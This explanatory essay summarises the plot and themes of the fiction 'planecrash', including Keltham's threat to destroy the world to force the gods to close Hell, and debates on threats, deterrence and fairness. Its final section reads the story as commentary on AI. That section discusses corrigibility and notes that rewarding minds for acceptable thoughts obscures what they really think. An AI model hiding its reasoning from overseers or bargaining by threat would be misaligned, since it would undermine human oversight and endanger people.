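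A fair split is harder still to define. In the children's next game, two players solve a puzzle together, and one of them may have to work much harder. Somebody suggests that both report their effort on a scale from 0 to 12 and divide the winnings in proportion. One reader pointed out that this gives the harder worker too much. Suppose one player needs three jellychips (the tokens they play for) to make up for their effort and the other needs one. Of the twelve they win, four cover the effort and eight are left. Splitting those eight evenly gives the players totals of seven and five, whereas the children's method gives them nine and three.

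Both methods depend on honest reports, which Keltham isn't getting. The rule protects him from a partner who asks for too much, but not from one who lies about what the deal involves.

### What the truth can destroy

The most dangerous skill Keltham teaches is noticing when you are deceiving yourself. Many people in Cheliax survive through self-deception. The authorities read minds and punish heresy, so people who don't believe what they say about Asmodeus learn to avoid noticing their disbelief. As Keltham's students get better at noticing, some find that their faith was a pretence they can no longer keep up, even to themselves, while the security wizards are still listening to their thoughts. Cheliax can't simply stop the lessons, because it wants the knowledge and Keltham expects his students to learn.

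Cheliax justifies its cruelty as a practical way to make people stronger and more useful. Carissa begins to wonder whether that is true, or whether Hell tortures people for pleasure even when this damages its own interests.

Before his first prayer, Keltham imagines a world where he is the average person, to help him decide what sort of god to address. Its people aren't Good by Golarion's standards, which he finds bizarre, but they keep their promises even when nobody would find out. Since honourable people can fall outside Good, he sees little reason to fear the word "Evil".

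At the end of the sixth thread, *what the truth can destroy*, Keltham has spent months on the Project and finally sees what Cheliax is and what his colleagues have been hiding from him. Korva then goes through the mistakes he has made since he arrived, in detail, and explains what Evil involves.

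## The plot from the discovery to the bargain with the gods

After Korva finishes, Keltham breaks with Cheliax and goes to Osirion, the pharaoh's country. He reads in a library there that has many spells Cheliax never mentioned. The prices of magic items would once have horrified him, but now they hardly register because he isn't sure the money is real.

He is also puzzled that nobody trades with other planets. Magic can carry people between them, so he would expect someone to take 100 pounds of spellsilver one way and bring 100 pounds of diamonds back. Since no aliens have come to trade or to help, he suspects that their worlds are disasters too, or that the gods are keeping them away. The Osirians find this an odd way to talk, because to them Golarion is "a pretty nice place to live".

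When Keltham has read enough, he learns that the Osirians have tracked down Ione, who is willing to sell them what she knows. They urge him to rest, perhaps at a monastery, but he accepts their offer of a magic tutor.

Osirion has an emergency plan for Cheliax. An envoy would teleport in with a peace treaty, and Osirion would destroy the country if Abrogail didn't sign within five minutes. The Osirians could send this envoy only if the pharaoh preferred destroying Cheliax to every other option he had, and if Keltham would help carry out the threat as well as make it. Both conditions hold, and Cheliax would know it, so the Osirians expect Abrogail to sign.

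Keltham can supply the means, because he works out that Wish, a very powerful spell that often leaves disasters behind, could probably make antimatter, which releases enormous energy when it meets ordinary matter. According to TV Tropes, he at one point gives a holy warrior of Iomedae a list of Wish wordings that would cause explosions of different sizes.

### Why Keltham would rather end the world

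A stock villain in dath ilani fiction decides that the suffering in the universe outweighs everything good in it, and sets out to destroy the universe so that nobody will suffer again. Keltham comes close to this position once he understands Hell, where a large share of Golarion's people go to suffer forever. He would rather destroy Golarion's universe, which the story calls Pharasma's Creation after the goddess who presides over it, than let the Evil afterlives continue.

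He died where nobody could save him and woke up somewhere else, and he thinks there are strong arguments that other people would too. Destroying the world might therefore move trillions of people elsewhere, though perhaps to places as unpleasant as Golarion has been for him. If he's wrong, they would stop existing, and he considers it murder either way.

Carissa disagrees with him. She thinks someone who vanishes from a billion universes and survives as a copy in another has lost almost everything. She calls his position "average utilitarianism", the view that what matters is how well lives go on average, not how many there are, and she thinks it sounds like something people made up to win philosophy arguments.

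Keltham traces his view of existence to relativity. Someone in a sealed room can't tell whether the room is still or moving at a steady speed, and under relativity there is no fact about which it is. He generalizes this to the claim that only relative quantities are real. But even if he is right about the physics, Carissa wouldn't have to care about averages.

Keltham also speculates that he didn't land in this universe by chance. Some powerful, distant entity may object to something in it and have sent him as the easiest way to stop it. Minds that care more about the worst things than the best would give up a lot to get rid of a god like Zon-Kuthon. Zon-Kuthon was probably once Dou-Bral, a god of beauty and love, until something flipped his preferences and left him hating whatever he had loved. Before Keltham met Carissa, he thought it obvious that all humans cared most about the worst things.

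### Carissa and Keltham in the Doombase

Carissa, who has also left Cheliax by this time, comes from Osirion to join Keltham in his hideout, the Doombase. In *the meeting of their minds*, they sit in a room where time runs fast and read each other's thoughts. Magic has made both of them extraordinarily intelligent.

Carissa has given up Asmodeus, who she thinks made a mistake by never negotiating for her loyalty. She wants someone to overthrow Hell, but she still believes that ceasing to exist is far worse than going there. Keltham's plan therefore risks the worst outcome she can imagine, and she thinks this is her fault.

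She hasn't replaced Hell's values with Keltham's. In her ideal civilisation, it would be wrong to kill anyone who can object, and wrong not to make new people if you could. Hurting people would be all right if you were good at it, and so would owning slaves you had made, or had saved when nobody else would.

She has covered a forty-foot wall with questions for her smarter self to answer. As soon as her mind expands, she looks for a way to overthrow Hell without risking the rest of creation. She finds none in the first six seconds and doubts that another minute would help.

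Carissa has been in constant anguish. To cope, she has pictured her thoughts hanging above a red-hot river, so that she could spot any thought the pain had touched and think it again. Now she decides that pain is a luxury because it doesn't help, and she gently lets go of it, little by little.

Keltham couldn't allow himself to dull his pain about killing everyone, because that would have made him readier to do it, and a fully consistent agent has almost no reason to change itself like that. If destruction is the best choice, the agent can choose it without changing its preferences. Changing them would only risk a wrong decision in some unlikely case where it should have stopped. So if Pharasma saw Keltham deaden his reluctance, it might look to her like extortion, as if he expected to lose his nerve and was changing himself so that he wouldn't, in the hope that she would give in.

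By the time of the meeting, Keltham has learned to set his pain aside. He plans to let himself feel it again before he touches the Starstone, the artifact that can turn a mortal into a god, so that he makes his last decision as someone who doesn't want to kill everyone but will do it anyway.

For a while he had hoped that the people in Hell weren't really there, which would have left him free to look after himself. He couldn't plan for both possibilities, and chose to act as if the people were real, "because he wasn't that selfish, in the end".

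He opens his mind to Carissa because she might find a safer plan. His own plan could release Rovagug, a monster that the gods imprisoned inside Golarion after it had eaten countless worlds. Even if they recaptured it, its escape would probably destroy one or two continents.

### The Starstone and the terms

A mortal who wants to use the Starstone has to get past a fortress meant to protect people from what happens to anyone who succeeds. Achaekek, a godlike being, also kills anyone who deliberately tries to become a god, but spares those who do so by accident. New gods seldom last long anyway, because the existing ones don't want them upsetting the balance of power.

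Keltham uses antimatter to get through the fortress. Antimatter can't hurt Achaekek, but a big enough explosion can move him, and the Starstone kills any god who touches it. This suggests that Keltham means to push Achaekek into the Starstone with an explosion. TV Tropes doesn't say so outright, but it does confirm that explosions are part of his plan to kill Achaekek.

Cayden Cailean, the god who made Pilar his oracle, holds off the other gods. Pilar once travelled to Elysium to punch him in the face, and he admitted that he keeps a human body so people can do so when he deserves it. Long ago, someone showed him a treaty and told him he would die unless he looked like a god who would predictably keep it, so he kept it. But prophecy no longer works on Golarion, and events there give him a reason to decide he is willing to die. He never much liked being a god, and he uses all his remaining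 power, knowing it will kill him, to give those heading for the Starstone time to reach it.

Keltham, Carissa and Pilar all become gods, according to TV Tropes. One reader's summary mentions only Keltham, but it skips most events to focus on his bargain, so the two accounts don't conflict. In *the meeting of their minds*, Keltham already considers that Carissa may have to become a god.

Keltham is only a minor god, but he knows physics that none of the others do. He makes weapons that can destroy the world and tells the gods he will use them if they can't reach an agreement. The gods agree to shut down Hell, stop holding back mortal technology and make some improvements to mortal life that require little of them. By the end, Carissa has become a goddess, and Keltham puts himself into long-term stasis to see whether he will feel less alien in this world's future than in its present.

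### Why the gods agree

This looks like blackmail, which the gods refuse to give in to. But the world already depended on a bargain when Keltham arrived. Several gods or groups of gods could destroy it. Asmodeus, for example, holds the key to Rovagug's prison. The terms of the bargain ensure that each of these gods or groups prefers not to destroy the world.

The gods also make smaller deals. According to the Glowfic Wiki, Asmodeus agreed with Milani, another deity, to reduce the number of souls that go to Hell. As a result, Hell orders the Chelish temples to stop forcing Evil deeds on children who seem fond of other children.

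A newcomer who can destroy the world can join the bargain only if they would honestly rather destroy it than leave it as it is. Some invented numbers illustrate why. Higher numbers are better, and each row has its own scale.

| | Status quo | Reform | Destruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The gods | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Keltham | −100 | 50 | −50 |
| Keltham, if he minded Hell less | −20 | 50 | −50 |

Keltham hates the thought of destroying the world, but he hates the status quo more. If the talks fail, he will destroy the world, which is worth −50 to him, rather than accept the status quo, which is worth −100. The gods would then get 0 instead of their current 100. Reform would give the gods 60 and Keltham 50, so both sides are better off with reform than with failed talks.

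In the last row, only his view of the status quo has changed. If the talks fail now, he would rather leave the world alone, because −20 is better than −50. His bomb only serves to frighten the gods into giving up 40 points, so they refuse. If they gave in, anyone who could get such a bomb would have a reason to make the same threat.

If the gods refuse, Keltham might still blow up the world out of spite. A god who judged each threat separately would give in whenever the chance of this was above 40%, because refusing would then be worth less than the 60 points from reform. So a blackmailer could get his way just by seeming unstable enough. The gods in the story avoid this by asking why someone would carry out the threat, and they can check the answer. This is presumably one reason for Keltham to become a god before he bargains, since Lawful gods can prove their honesty to each other.

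The numbers also show why Keltham was afraid to dull his pain. Suppose his horror at killing everyone had made him value destruction at −120, below the status quo at −100. Numbing himself could have raised that value to −50, so that his numbers matched the second row. But the gods would have seen that he had originally preferred the status quo and had altered himself to get a better deal.

The gods' differing interests make the bargain harder. Closing Hell must be far worse for Asmodeus than for Iomedae, and he can release Rovagug, so the new terms have to leave him still preferring the world's survival to its end. Many possible deals would be better for everyone than destruction, and the rule about unfair offers that Keltham taught his students is meant for choosing between them.

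### Why Nethys mustn't help

Nethys, Ione's god, can see alternate versions of Golarion and communicate with his other selves. He has already watched several versions of these events. He prefers the world after Keltham's bargain to the status quo but doesn't prefer destruction to the status quo, so his preferences are like those in the last row of the table. If Keltham succeeded only because of Nethys, the other gods would treat Keltham's demands as a threat from Nethys and refuse to negotiate.

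Nethys therefore only does things that all the major gods would approve of afterwards. He limits the damage to bystanders and nudges Keltham to be a little friendlier in the final talks. He never removes an obstacle from Keltham's path until Keltham has shown that he could overcome it alone.

One of his schemes seems to stretch this rule. According to notes on the Glowfic Wiki, Nethys knows about the story's readers, whose attention makes events more real. To make four numbered scenarios that he likes more likely, he arranges for an interesting thought to appear where readers will see it, but only if events follow one of the four. It's hard to see how that differs from helping, unless the other gods would have approved of all four.

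Nethys also thinks an unknown entity may have designed the whole situation as a game, partly because Keltham keeps making correct predictions based on the conventions of dath ilani games.

### Threat or deterrent?

L Rudolf L, who reviewed the story, objects that Yudkowsky never works out the difference between a threat and a deterrent. In Yudkowsky's view, you should ignore threats, so that nobody gains by making them, but commit to punishing certain behaviour to deter it. But one side's deterrent can look like a threat to the other.

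The gods' test doesn't solve this. A bank might announce that it will blow up its own vault if anyone tries to rob it, and a robber might threaten to blow up the same vault unless the bank pays. Neither wants an explosion for its own sake, so both fail the test. One commenter, who used a similar example, argued that morality can't separate the two cases either, because decision theory is supposed to work whatever an agent values. The commenter joked that people call their own threats credible commitments and other people's threats escalation or blackmail.

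Another commenter thought the objection missed the point, because refusing a threat only means ensuring that the other side can't expect to gain more than its fair share by making it. If the other side does the same to you, it is only protecting its own share. This works when the two sides roughly agree on what is fair. L Rudolf L had used the Shapley value to define fairness. It gives each person the average of what they add to a group, over every order in which its members could have joined. The commenter replied that a consistent agent can have other ideas of fairness, and pointed to the ROSE value, an alternative that came out of an attempt to predict the ending of *planecrash*.

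In one example, a silk merchant who accepts losing half the silk to each highwayman as fair has only an eighth left after three robberies. One reader answered that the merchant should burn all the silk rather than give a robber even 1%. But a highwayman who has influence over the gangs along the next 20 miles and sells safe passage is offering a real service, and the merchant should work out what it's worth.

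That is a sensible way to tell robbery from trade, but it makes Keltham look like a robber. The merchant is better off for meeting the highwayman who sells protection, whereas most of the gods would be better off if Keltham had never arrived. He gets a deal because he truly prefers destruction. By the same logic, a robber who sincerely loved burning silk would deserve a share of it. The gods' suspicion of pawns and of people who alter themselves prevents anyone from creating such a robber on purpose, but it doesn't stop a robber who always loved burning silk.

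Another commenter accepted a similar view, arguing that people in Yudkowsky's fiction cooperate when their values overlap enough for both to gain, and otherwise each side does what it must to stop the other. They called the second case "not quite a threat". This fits Keltham and Asmodeus well, but two strangers could not easily use it to tell which case they are in.

### Reading it as a story about AI

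Some readers think much of the story is about building artificial general intelligence. The gods resemble superintelligences that can barely communicate with humans. In one scene, Irori, the god of self-perfection, tries to apologise to Carissa for thinking she needed his help, and the narrator warns that little of this will reach her. Aspexia, the Chelish high priestess, cares about what AI researchers call corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction instead of acting on your own idea of what your master wants. One reader thought the story had given many people a feel for corrigibility before they read anything technical about it. The same reader took Cheliax's mind-reading to show that rewarding minds for acceptable thoughts makes it harder to find out what they really think.

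L Rudolf L agreed that fiction is a good way to communicate a worldview, but pointed out that Yudkowsky writes worlds where his worldview wins. The arrangement of the gods is "quite fine-tuned" to make corrigibility and Yudkowsky's decision theory important, so an idea's success there is weaker evidence that it would work in the real world. For example, Keltham's bargain at the end depends on gods who can check what he honestly prefers.
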